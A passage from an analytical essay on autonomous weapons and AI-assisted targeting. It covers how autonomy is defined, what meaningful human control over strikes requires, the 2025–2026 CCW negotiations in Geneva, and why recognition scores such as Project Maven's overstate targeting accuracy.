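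Suchman took the argument to diplomats at a meeting of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in Geneva in April 2016. *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction* (Suchman, 2016) again described autonomy as a capacity of arrangements. But when the chair's questions brought up levels, she replied that only automation comes in degrees. In her view, a weapon becomes autonomous at a definite point, when its design no longer requires human control over selecting and attacking targets. This is compatible with her description of autonomy as a capacity of arrangements, because the dividing line depends on what people have to do and not on how sophisticated the software is.

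Her briefing mainly contrasts two kinds of rule. A machine rule has the form "if condition, then action", such as "if a radar signal matches a stored pattern, attack its source". The designer has to state the condition precisely enough for sensor readings to determine whether it is met. A military rule such as "attack only combatants", like the checkpoint rule about hostile intent, deliberately leaves soldiers to judge whether it applies. The law does not supply a precise condition, since the First Additional Protocol essentially defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant, which gives a programmer no features to look for in an image.

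Suchman also used a distinction from David Parnas, a computer scientist who criticised the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s. Simulations can test whether a program follows its specification, but they cannot guarantee that the specification will suit a real battle. She concluded that autonomous weapons aimed at people could not comply with the law and that states should prohibit them. Her argument does not cover defensive weapons that respond to unambiguous signals from unmanned devices, such as a ship's gun that fires at missiles.

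The contrast between rules is less reliable than it was in 2016. "If condition, then action" exactly describes a mine that explodes under a certain range of weights. It fits the Meteor air-to-air missile less well. Boulanin explains that the missile compares possible routes to a target that someone has already chosen and takes the quickest and most economical. No programmer wrote a rule for each route. Language models fit the description even less well, since they can respond to imprecise instructions.

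Suchman's point about accountability is stronger, because it does not depend on how the software works. After a wrongful shooting, a soldier can explain why the rule seemed to apply. A court can compare that explanation with what the soldier knew and punish the soldier. A language model can produce an explanation too, but a court cannot hold it responsible, so a person has to answer for a judgement they may not have made.

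### Separate dimensions

Armed forces still need a way to compare one weapon with another. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, offered one in a NATO volume, Williams and Scharre's *Autonomous Systems*. He argued that people use the word for three separate things:

- the relationship of command between person and machine, which the phrases "in", "on" and "out of the loop" describe;
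- the sophistication of the machine's decision-making;
- the task that the machine performs.

A machine's complexity, the human role in its operation, and the task it performs can vary independently. A mine and a toaster are both simple, and both operate without human involvement once they are on, but their tasks carry very different risks. Scharre therefore considers it meaningless to call a machine autonomous without naming the task.

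Boulanin, writing for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), uses the same dimensions but puts the task first. He sorts autonomous functions into movement, self-maintenance, cooperation with other machines or people, intelligence gathering and the use of force. He advises diplomats to discuss "autonomy in weapon systems" and to stop arguing about the level at which a whole system becomes autonomous. He also warns them against looking only at targeting, because image-processing software for navigation may have much in common with software that recognises targets.

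Scharre and Boulanin agree with Suchman that a single level of autonomy describes a weapon poorly. Their approach lets a buyer check the answers in advance, for instance by testing whether an operator can interrupt an attack. But "on the loop" covers an operator with two minutes to intervene as well as one with two seconds. A useful description would list the functions and the conditions under which the crew will have to supervise them.

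### Where states draw the line

The definition of "autonomous weapon" determines which weapons a treaty on them would cover. The 2023 wording of the American definition, quoted by Bareis and Bächle in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, covers weapons that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". According to Boulanin, Britain in 2011 reserved the term for systems "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction" and of choosing their own course of action. Boulanin also records a 2016 Swiss proposal to include any weapon that can carry out tasks governed by the law of war while partly or fully replacing a human in the use of force.

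On a plain reading, these definitions sort weapons as follows.

| Weapon | United States (2023) | Britain (2011) | Switzerland (2016) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goalkeeper in automatic mode | Yes, although the crew can stop it | No | Yes |
| Harpy, an Israeli munition that searches for enemy radars and dives into them | Yes | No | Yes |
| SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry gun that reportedly needs human authorisation to fire | No | No | Probably, because it partly replaces a sentry |
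| An aircraft that receives a broad goal and plans its own attack | Yes | Arguably | Yes |

The British definition is close to the philosopher's sense of autonomy. A government that adopted it could support a ban on autonomous weapons and still buy Harpy, which according to Scharre has been sold to Turkey, South Korea, China and India. The American and Swiss definitions cover weapons that many navies already rely on, so a state that adopted either one would probably want to regulate some autonomous weapons and prohibit others. Bareis and Bächle write that fully autonomous weapons, completely beyond human control, are largely a conceptual possibility. Whether that is reassuring depends on the definition, because Harpy can attack a radar without anyone approving that particular target.

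Even the American wording leaves room for dispute about what "selecting" a target means. In a 2013 test off California, a bomber launched an experimental version of the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile. According to a New York Times report quoted in Geographical Imaginations, the missile cut contact with its operators halfway through the flight, picked one of three ships and hit it. The Pentagon called the missile semiautonomous. The physicist Mark Gubrud, a critic of such weapons, called it "artificial intelligence outside human control", and Scharre said it was valid to ask whether the missile had crossed the line from semiautonomous to autonomous.

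If the target is the enemy fleet, a person selected it and the missile only found it, but if each ship is a separate target, the missile selected the target. This distinction would matter a great deal if one of the three ships were a hospital ship.

### The label "AI"

The term "AI" causes similar confusion. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that critics and governments should name the particular kind of system they mean. It distinguishes software that processes intelligence or nominates targets from weapons with limited "last mile" autonomy, aircraft that can carry out a whole mission, and swarms. Armed forces also use AI to schedule repairs, refuel aircraft and search regulations.

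These systems go wrong in different ways, so evidence about one fault is little help in assessing the others. Face recognition may be less reliable for some ethnic groups, while software that analyses intercepted speech may flag a harmless local expression as suspicious. A program that predicts when aircraft need repairs may learn too little about the worst failures because the data was lost in the crashes.

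Wood and colleagues also separate two forms of "last mile" autonomy. Some munitions, among which they include the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, make the final choice of target within limits that operators have set. Other weapons continue on their own only if they lose contact with their operators, such as drones fitted with a module that the Ukrainian company TAF Drones sells as a defence against jamming. Full mission autonomy goes much further. The German company Helsing has tested software that flew a Gripen fighter, supervised by a person on board, against another Gripen flown by a pilot. A rule about "AI weapons" would treat all these systems alike, despite their different degrees of autonomy.

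Sorting systems by type helps anyone writing a test or a law, but it can hide what happens when armed forces connect them. Suppose target-nomination software correctly identifies a truck as a missile launcher, and an officer approves a lawful strike on it. The drone loses its radio link on the way and continues, as its designers intended. By the time it arrives, the launcher has left and a similar truck has parked nearby. The drone's last-mile software attacks that truck because it is the best match for the picture. Nobody chose the truck, and a separate review of each component could easily miss why it was hit.

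## Meaningful human control: what it requires and whether approval supplies it

The officer who approved the strike on the missile launcher did not choose the truck that the drone hit. The fourth assumption is that a person who approves a strike controls it. Approvers have the real power to refuse, but since 2013 diplomats, lawyers and philosophers have argued about what else control requires. Most of that argument concerns "meaningful human control", the proposed requirement that people have enough information, time and power to decide on each use of force and to answer for it.

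### What an approver would need

Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in a 2013 paper on British policy. The government had promised that its weapons would always be under human control, and the group wanted it to explain what that meant for each attack.

Article 36 later based its case on two premises. The first is that almost everyone agrees a machine should not apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses a button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, does not really control what happens. The second premise contradicts the fourth assumption.

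The group and others who took up the idea usually list five conditions. For an officer deciding whether to approve a strike on a truck that Maven has marked as a launcher, they would mean the following:

- Information: the officer knows what the truck is, who is near it, and what the software's score does and doesn't measure.
- Time: the officer can examine the evidence and ask for more before the decision is due.
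- Predictability: the officer can foresee what the software and the weapon will do in these conditions.
- Power to intervene: the officer can refuse, and can stop the attack if something changes.
- Accountability: someone who had a real choice will have to answer for the result.

Approval by itself guarantees only that someone had the chance to refuse and that the record shows who approved. In the 2026 campaign against Iran, US forces using Maven struck a target about every four minutes on average. That average doesn't show how long each decision took, because many people were working at once and staff may have prepared some targets long before. Officers who used Lavender, an Israeli system that listed suspected militants, have described approvals that took seconds.

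Even a careful officer with plenty of time can add very little without independent information. Suppose software proposes 100 targets, of which 10 are wrong, and nothing on the screen distinguishes the wrong ones. A cautious officer who refuses 10 will, on average, cancel nine correct strikes and one mistaken one, so 10 percent of the remaining strikes will still be mistakes. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite contrary evidence, would make this worse, but the problem exists without it.

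### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed the best-known theory of such control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They drew on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's view that people control an action when it comes from a process of their own that responds to reasons. A driver who would brake for a child has this kind of control, but would lose it during a seizure.

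Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the idea to whole systems of people and machines, and set two conditions:

- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. One way to test this is to imagine that the facts had given a good reason not to strike, and ask whether the strike would still have gone ahead.
- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

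Suppose a decision-support system marks a warehouse as an arms depot because lorries visit it at night and a phone linked to an armed group has been inside. An officer looks at a satellite picture and a score of 0.9, and approves the strike. If the lorries had been delivering flour, an analyst who checked with aid agencies might have called off the strike. But if nobody had a source that could have revealed the deliveries, the system fails the tracking condition, even though a person approved the strike.

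Tracing may fail as well. The officer knows the law but thinks 0.9 means a 90 percent chance that the building is a depot. The developer knows that the number only measures resemblance to earlier depots, but doesn't know that officers read it as a probability. Investigators can easily find out who approved the strike, but they may not find anyone who understood what the whole system was doing.

An autonomous weapon can fare better. Suppose a commander sends Harpy, the radar-hunting munition, over a stretch of desert for two hours, after staff have checked that only enemy air defence units operate radars there. Harpy cannot detect civilians, but the limits on area and time protect them as long as none enter the area. If the commander understands the munition and accepts responsibility for the attack, Harpy arguably meets both conditions. The same munition would fail the tracking condition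 over a city, where the enemy might park a radar beside a clinic.

The theory therefore separates control from approval, but it doesn't set a threshold for adequate control. No system responds to every fact that might matter, so someone still has to decide which ones it must respond to. The tracking condition also needs the word "moral", because without it, a weapon that carried out a commander's wish to kill civilians would meet the condition.

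### How much control soldiers had before

In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre warned against holding new weapons to a standard that ordinary weapons have never met. Bomber crews in the Second World War often had little idea where their bombs would land, and nobody can call back an artillery shell. Horowitz and Scharre proposed that people should make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons, that they should know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to judge whether an attack is lawful, and that proper design, testing and training should ensure effective control. They did not require a way to stop every weapon after launch.

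A weapon can be under control even if nobody can recall it. But past practice is a poor guide to what states should accept. Most states have banned anti-personnel mines, partly because the people who lay them cannot control who steps on them. A searching munition also differs from a shell because its target depends on what it finds along the way rather than on where a gunner aims it.

In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof also questioned the picture of one operator facing one machine. She argued that armed forces spread control across the whole targeting process. A pilot who drops a satellite-guided bomb through cloud may never see the target, but analysts have already identified it, lawyers have reviewed the attack, specialists have chosen the bomb and a commander has accepted the risk. The organisation may control the attack quite well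 even though the pilot alone seems to control very little.

The best defence of quick approval is that the last person in the process doesn't have to repeat everyone else's work, just as a surgeon doesn't have to repeat the laboratory's blood tests. But this defence holds only if the earlier checks are independent of one another. If the analyst, the lawyer and the commander all rely on the same mistaken record in Maven, none of them has independently checked the target. Computers are taking over several of the human steps in Maven, so it matters whether any separate source of evidence remains.

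### Who takes the blame

When control is spread across an organisation, blame may still fall on one person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared this to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", a human operator with limited control takes the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

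One of Elish's cases was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel seemed to indicate that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misread the situation and made it worse, and much of the blame fell on them. Another case was Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little practice at flying by hand at that altitude stalled the aircraft.

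The officer who approves a strike on a flour warehouse could be in a similar position. The record shows who clicked "approve", but it may not show who decided how many targets the office had to process daily or who left the satellite picture out of date. Maven's data tags could help trace responsibility if investigators also use them to examine the choices of commanders and suppliers. Otherwise, the tags will mainly make it easier to blame the officer.

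Elish's cases show how blame can be misplaced, but not how often this happens. Operators are sometimes at fault, and an officer who ignores a clear warning that children are in the building should not escape punishment just because the software was also bad.

In *Autonomous Weapons Systems, Artificial Intelligence, and the Problem of Meaningful Human Control* (2021), the political theorist Elke Schwarz argued that the harm goes beyond unfair blame, because working inside a human-machine system changes how operators think about right and wrong. The system presents people as data, and its speed gives operators little chance to doubt. Over time, they may come to treat killing as a processing task. Adding a human approver then provides less control than it appears to, because the system has already shaped the judgement the approver is supposed to contribute.

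If Schwarz is right, giving officers more time or clearer displays would not be enough for meaningful control. But the claim is partly psychological, and philosophy can't establish how strong the effect is. Officers also reduced people to marks on maps long before AI, and a system that took over routine work could in principle give them more time to think about each case.

Suchman had argued in Geneva for a ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people. Later, in *Il/legal War* (2025), she argued that the question of meaningful human control should extend from military operations to the democratic control of war. An officer might have good information, ample time and full power to refuse a strike, yet carry it out in a war that no legislature approved and that the public knows almost nothing about. Better control over each strike would not change that. Legislatures and voters would need to know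 where their forces are fighting, on what legal authority, and what harm the fighting does to people.

A good reason to keep the two questions apart is that the law of war applies equally to both sides, so a just cause doesn't excuse careless attacks. Democratic control also doesn't guarantee restraint, because voters may support a brutal campaign. But Suchman's proposal draws attention to decisions that someone approving targets can't make, such as whether to start a war or pay for a system that can propose hundreds of targets a day.

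### Is the standard too vague?

A common objection is that nobody can enforce "meaningful" control because every government can claim to have it. Rebecca Crootof, a legal scholar, observed in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016) that the phrase had attracted wide support partly because people did not agree on what it required. She wanted existing law to set the minimum, so that nobody could use the phrase to weaken that law. The Pentagon's preferred phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is just as open to interpretation.

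The CCW's expert group on autonomous weapons spent years on a variant of meaningful human control, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* lists basic questions the group's chair still had to ask about it. They include whether people could exercise such control indirectly, before the system selects a target, and which circumstances should determine how much control is necessary and when.

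Defenders of the standard reply that the law of war is full of words like this, such as "feasible" precautions and "excessive" harm. Lawyers work out what they mean by applying them to cases. This is a fair reply, but the process is slow when governments keep most of the cases secret.

Another reply is to break the standard into measures that an inspector could check, such as limits on the area a weapon may search, how long it may operate and how many attacks it may make before someone has to authorise it again. A treaty could set numerical limits, but one that suited a ship's gun would make no sense for a munition that searches for radars.

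States could also ban some uses outright, which would avoid having to judge the quality of control in the hardest cases. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) recommends banning autonomous weapons that target people and limiting others to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary service. The bus may be a lawful target while it carries soldiers but protected by the time an autonomous weapon finds it, whereas a tank remains military. Such rules are easier to enforce, but they also forbid some lawful attacks.

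### What states wrote down

From 2024 to 2026, the expert group on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) worked on a draft that its Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. Its *Rolling text* (18 December 2025) describes such a system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". Under this description, a system still qualifies if a person sets the parameters of the target.

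The main control clause stated that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" for the use and effects of these weapons to comply with international law. States should ensure it by several measures:

- a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations;
- limits on the types of target, duration, area and number of engagements;
- a bar on the system significantly changing its own mission without human intervention;
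- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism by which it disables or destroys itself.

These measures resemble Article 36's conditions, and they would help explain why using Harpy over an empty desert differs from using it over a city. But the description does not cover software that only recommends a target to a person. The draft therefore excludes an officer who approves Maven's proposals without reading them, although that officer may have less control than the commander who launches Harpy. By leaving out such software, the draft in effect accepts the fourth assumption.

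The text was already weaker by the end of 2025. Article 36's *Key comments on the current CCW GGE 'rolling text' on autonomous weapons* welcomed an earlier version that combined a duty to ensure control with a prohibition. In January 2026, Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* objected that the new version kept the duty but did not make clear that a lack of control should lead to a ban. The campaigners also wanted the group to restore a requirement that a weapon's effects be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The chair put similar wording into the draft report in July, but the group later removed it.

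At the last session, which began on 31 August, states argued over the chair's proposal to change "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". The chair also proposed adding that people could exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determined that the use of the weapon would comply with the law. Delegates' reasons appear in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial, machine-generated transcript.

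Israel supported the new order because the old one could suggest that someone had to control the weapon continuously. Its delegate argued that people can also exercise judgement through design, mission planning and the decision to activate a weapon. Singapore objected to an Irish proposal that people should keep the capacity to act on their judgement throughout the operation. Its delegate pointed out that in air defence a threat can arrive within seconds, too fast for anyone to intervene meaningfully.

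Norway answered that the Irish wording did not require constant control, but that people must be able to apply a judgement to the weapon whenever the law calls for one. Norway also warned that a decision made before activation may not be enough, because attackers must take constant care and reassess when circumstances change. The ICRC took a middle position, holding that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon but does require people to control the weapon's effects in each attack.

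Pakistan's objection is the most relevant to approval. Its delegate noted that under the chair's wording, a commander could satisfy the clause by deciding in good faith that an attack would be lawful, even if no one could restrain the weapon afterwards. The delegate distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, the ability to act. An approver can be very careful and still lack the capacity to prevent a mistake.

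The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The chair and several governments describe the report in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting held the following week. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists what the final text left out. These accounts suggest the following changes.

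| Subject | December 2025 text | September 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Main phrase | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment", which people may exercise directly or indirectly |
| Applicable law | International law, especially the law of war | International law that applies in armed conflict |
| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations | No reference |
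| A system changing its own mission | Not significantly, without human intervention | No agreed limit, according to France |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account | No reference |
| Making or transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law | States shall refrain | The chair removed the paragraph |

In another United Nations transcript, the chair said he cut the paragraph on manufacture and transfer because some states would not accept "shall", which implied a treaty, and "should" might weaken existing duties. The missing limit on systems that change their own mission may matter more as armed forces adopt agents that can revise their plans.

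The report settled part of the dispute over what "selecting" a target means. On the last evening, according to a United Nations transcript, the chair recorded that the description depends on what a system can do, not on what its designers intended. On that reading, a ship's gun that can fire by itself is covered even when the crew approves each shot. He also distinguished a particular formation that officers have identified from a class of targets within which the system makes its own choice. A missile sent to hit any warship of a certain type would count as autonomous, but one sent against a fleet that officers had already located might not.

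### The Review Conference of November 2026

The report left the CCW's member states to decide what to do next at their Seventh Review Conference, which began in Geneva on 16 November. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), a campaigners' count, put support for negotiations based on the group's text at 76 states by early September, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties. Reuters, in The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026), also reported that most parties supported negotiating binding rules. The conference's chair proposed a two-year mandate to negotiate a legally binding protocol.

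Supporters gave several reasons at the United Nations preparatory meeting. Austria wanted legal clarity because differing national interpretations could undermine the law. South Africa found it hard to justify more open-ended talks after over a decade of them. Panama suggested that if the group got no mandate to negotiate, it should meet for no more than five days. According to Reuters, the ICRC's reason was that existing law does not adequately address the specific risks of autonomous weapons.

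Russia's delegate replied that international law already applies in full to weapons that use AI, and saw no convincing case for new restrictions. He said human control was important but each state should decide how to exercise it. He also expected autonomous weapons to reduce the harm of war, a claim about accuracy for which he gave no evidence. The United States argued that experts needed more time to work out how existing rules apply and when states should review modified weapons. It preferred guidelines and proposed five years of talks towards a non-binding agreement. India also wanted discussions to continue, and did not want rules to stigmatise new technology or hold back legitimate research.

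The two sides are closer on principle than their votes suggest, since Russia and the United States both accept that people have a role in keeping the use of these weapons lawful. The sides disagree mainly about who decides whether a state has done enough. If each government chooses its own methods, a quick approval or a single decision before launch can count as control whenever that government says it does. A protocol with specific limits would give other states a standard to check against, although it would still need a way to obtain evidence from secret operations.

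The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes the bargaining, much of which took place behind closed doors. He supports a treaty, and some of his details come from corridor conversations. By his account, supporters of a treaty gave up the word "protocol" during the last night and accepted "an instrument" that might or might not be binding. At about two in the morning, they offered to "negotiate" one that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly rejected that wording too, and by half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions was gone.

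States accepted this wording on Saturday, 21 November. Jurist reported that the expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

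Any state will be able to block a binding protocol in 2028 as well. Løvold concludes that governments that want strict rules will have to negotiate them elsewhere, as others did with the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines. South Africa had warned in September that moving the talks would deepen divisions. A separate treaty could require much more control than the September report does, but the United States and Russia could refuse to join it, as they did with the mine treaty.

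## Accuracy: what recognition tests and casualty counts measure

Russia's delegate in Geneva expected autonomous weapons to reduce the harm of war, and supporters of Maven make similar claims for software that proposes targets. Both claims rely on the third assumption, that more data and faster processing make targeting more accurate. Recognition tests and casualty records both provide evidence about this assumption, but they measure different kinds of accuracy.

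### Hitting a target and choosing the right one

In Afghanistan in 2001, American troops called in a strike with a device whose battery then ran out. When the device came back on, its coordinates had reset to its own position, and the missile hit the Americans. Manson told Hendrix this story to show why operators need to know where their technology fails. Engineers usually measure a weapon's accuracy by how close it lands to its aim point, so they would count this strike as accurate.

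In *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy* (2020), Suchman argues that claims for precise weapons confuse whether a weapon hits its designated target with whether that target was legitimate. Better guidance helps only with the first. She quotes John Brennan, President Obama's counterterrorism adviser, who argued in 2012 that drones were so precise that they distinguished terrorists from civilians perhaps better than any earlier weapon. But people, not the missile's guidance, have to make that distinction beforehand, using video, phone records and informants.

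The title of Suchman's article refers to *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a study of American nuclear missiles by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie. MacKenzie showed how much engineers had to assume to establish a missile's accuracy. For example, they fired test missiles from California to an atoll in the Pacific, but in a war the missiles would have flown over the Arctic, and critics doubted that results from one route would hold on the other. Suchman asks the same kind of question about drone strikes, where the uncertainty begins with identifying the target, which was not in doubt when Cold War planners aimed at missile silos.

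Her best example is a phrase from a 2017 news report on Maven, "ISIS pickup truck". For Maven's first training set, people labelled 150,000 images by hand, using 38 categories that the Pentagon has not explained in detail. A picture can show that something is a pickup truck, but "ISIS" has to come from another source, such as an informant or a phone signal. If a labeller attaches that word to the picture, the classifier will learn whatever visible features happened to go with it, perhaps a mounted gun or a truck colour common in the district.

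Where fighters look like everyone else, some intelligence officials have tried to identify them by their movements. In 2013 Letitia Long, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the US government, promoted "activity-based intelligence". In this approach, software learns the normal pattern of life in a place and flags departures from it. It might flag a van that stops at several houses before dawn, but the video would look the same whether the driver was delivering bread or explosives.

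*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a strike in Syria in October 2019, on the night US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, who said that they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim. A recognition test would score the detection as a success because there was a vehicle, but whether the strike was accurate depends on who was in it.

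Both kinds of error can occur in one attack. Moffett (2026) reports in *Faster, not wiser* that on 6 July 2026 Russia sent drones to Zaporizhzhia in Ukraine with software trained to find fuel canisters, some of which were near a petrol station. One drone strayed from its flight path and killed three people who were running for shelter. Moffett's main objection would apply even if the drone had hit its target, because he argues that treating every fuel canister as a target is probably a war crime.

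Suchman concludes that automated analysis "can only serve to exacerbate" unlawful targeting, which goes further than this distinction allows. Sharper pictures resolve some doubts about physical objects, and how much this helps depends on the war. A Russian tank in Ukraine is a lawful target almost wherever it stands, so recognising it settles most of the legal question. Kraus (2026) reports in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, that the 18th Airborne Corps once used Maven to pass 267 possible targets to Ukraine in a day. Recognising the object settles much less of the legal question when fighters wear no uniforms and drive ordinary cars.

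### A worked example

Recognition scores are most misleading when targets are rare. Suppose a city has 10,000 buildings, 100 of them valid military targets. A classifier finds 90 percent of the targets and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other buildings.

| | Valid targets | Other buildings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

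The classifier sorted 9,495 of the 10,000 buildings correctly, so its accuracy is about 95 percent. But only 90 of the 585 buildings it flagged are targets, so its precision, the share of flagged buildings that really are targets, is about 15 percent. Precision is low because only 100 of the buildings are targets. The classifier flags 90 percent of those, but it also wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 9,900, which adds 495 false alarms. A program that never flagged anything would classify 99 percent of the buildings correctly.

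Precision also depends on where people use the classifier. On a military base with 100 valid targets among 200 buildings, the same classifier would flag 90 targets and five other buildings, a precision of about 95 percent. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, made a related point in 2017 when he said that terrorism was a hard problem for AI because it is so rare, by which he meant that there were too few examples to learn from. Even with plenty of examples, the rarity of terrorism would still fill the list of flagged cases with false alarms.

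Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who directed Project Maven, said in 2017 that before labelling drone video, staff had to clean it up and find "the juicy parts where there's activity". Selecting footage this way is sensible for training a classifier, but if testers use similar clips, targets will be much more common in the test than in a live feed, and the test will overstate the classifier's precision.

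More data can greatly improve precision. Suppose a second source, such as intercepted radio traffic, has the same error rates as the classifier but makes its mistakes independently. About 81 valid targets and 25 other buildings would pass both checks, raising precision from 15 to about 76 percent, but the force would miss 19 valid targets instead of 10. This is the strongest argument for the third assumption, and it holds as long as the second source does not share the faults of the first.

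Sources often share the fault of an outdated list. A target can become civilian after someone draws up the list. The school that an American missile hit in Minab, for instance, had stood inside a naval compound until a wall separated it between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis reported in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). If nine of the 90 targets that the classifier found had become civilian in this way, only 81 of the 585 flagged buildings would be valid, and true precision would fall to about 14 percent. The reported score would stay at 15 percent, because the testers would be checking the classifier against the old list.

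The error causes a drop of only one or two percentage points at first, but it matters more as the analysts remove false alarms. If they use the same list to remove all 495, they will be left with 90 buildings and an apparently perfect record, even though one in ten of those buildings will be civilian. The reported error rate of about 10 percent for Israel's Lavender system also depends on who decided which men were militants.

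### Maven's published scores

The best-known scores for Maven come from its early years. In February 2024, Bloomberg published Pentagon data in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts in the 18th Airborne Corps. In bad conditions, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) reproduces the opening of the Bloomberg report, which describes a 2020 exercise in North Carolina. A program searched satellite images and suggested a target, soldiers confirmed it, and the system then sent a message to a rocket launcher. The target was a decommissioned tank, so nobody had to determine which side it belonged to.

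Figures like these appear to give the share of real objects that Maven found. They leave out false alarms, so nobody can calculate precision from them. Kraus gives a rough figure for precision from the first deployment in Somalia, where more than half of Maven's detections were wrong.

Maven also compares better with human analysts than the recognition rates suggest. If analysts have time to watch only a tenth of the video, they will find 84 percent of the objects in that tenth, or about 8 percent of all the objects. Software that watches all of it will find 60 percent. The software is therefore more useful for searching a province for missile launchers, though an analyst is still preferable when deciding whether to destroy a particular truck.

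These scores are out of date, because developers have since retrained and replaced the models and added language models. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (March 2026) still gave the figure of below 30 percent in the present tense, for desert where the weather can change the landscape abruptly. The article also discussed the war with Iran, but the figure does not measure how Maven performed there.

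Testing has become more formal. DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* (2024) reported that NGA was starting a scheme to assess how robust and reliable such models are. MeriTalk later reported that NGA had drawn up formal evaluation criteria and a standard "model card", and had accredited two models, one of them from Maven. This is a clear improvement on sending untried software to Somalia. However, NGA does not appear to have published newer scores, and its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* uses the phrase "high accuracy" to describe Maven. CSIS also writes that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour, but its evidence is about speed and staffing.

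Officials give figures for speed more readily than for accuracy. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, told a conference in 2025 that one targeting cell had gone from sensing to engagement in minutes instead of hours during an exercise (Breaking Defense, 2025). Another official told The Cipher Brief that the best measure of "what kind of a year you're having" was how fast the models process images, and that delays had fallen by 80 percent in a year. Suchman objects that this treats speed as a proxy for validity.

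Speed improves accuracy when delay causes the error, as when a launcher drives off before a slow report arrives. But Army leaders hope to use Maven to make 1,000 "high-quality" targeting decisions in an hour. If a cell of 20 people shared these equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. That might be enough to dismiss an obvious false alarm, but it is very little time to find out whether a list is out of date.

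### How AI could reduce civilian deaths

The roboticist Ronald Arkin made the best-known case that robots could eventually behave better than soldiers, though not perfectly, in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He cited a survey of American troops in Iraq in which fewer than half agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. He argued that a robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until the target is confirmed. It also doesn't act out of fear or revenge, and it can combine more sensors than a soldier can. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", a program that would check each attack against the law of war and block any that broke it.

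The point about self-protection is a good one, but it supports removing people from danger more than it supports using AI. Drone crews are also out of danger, and they still make mistakes. In 2010, a crew in Nevada helped misidentify a group of vehicles in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, and US forces killed 23 unarmed people. Suchman cites the political theorist Lauren Wilcox, who argues that sharper vision is unlikely to prevent such mistakes when the people watching already feel that those on the screen are dangerous. Software would not share that feeling, but it could learn something similar from those people's labels.

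Larry Lewis, who studied civilian casualties in Afghanistan for the US military, looks at the causes of past mistakes to find tasks that software could do. It could warn a crew that someone has walked into the blast area since staff estimated the harm from a strike. It could also detect that the car on the screen is no longer the one analysts had been following, or recognise a red cross on a roof.

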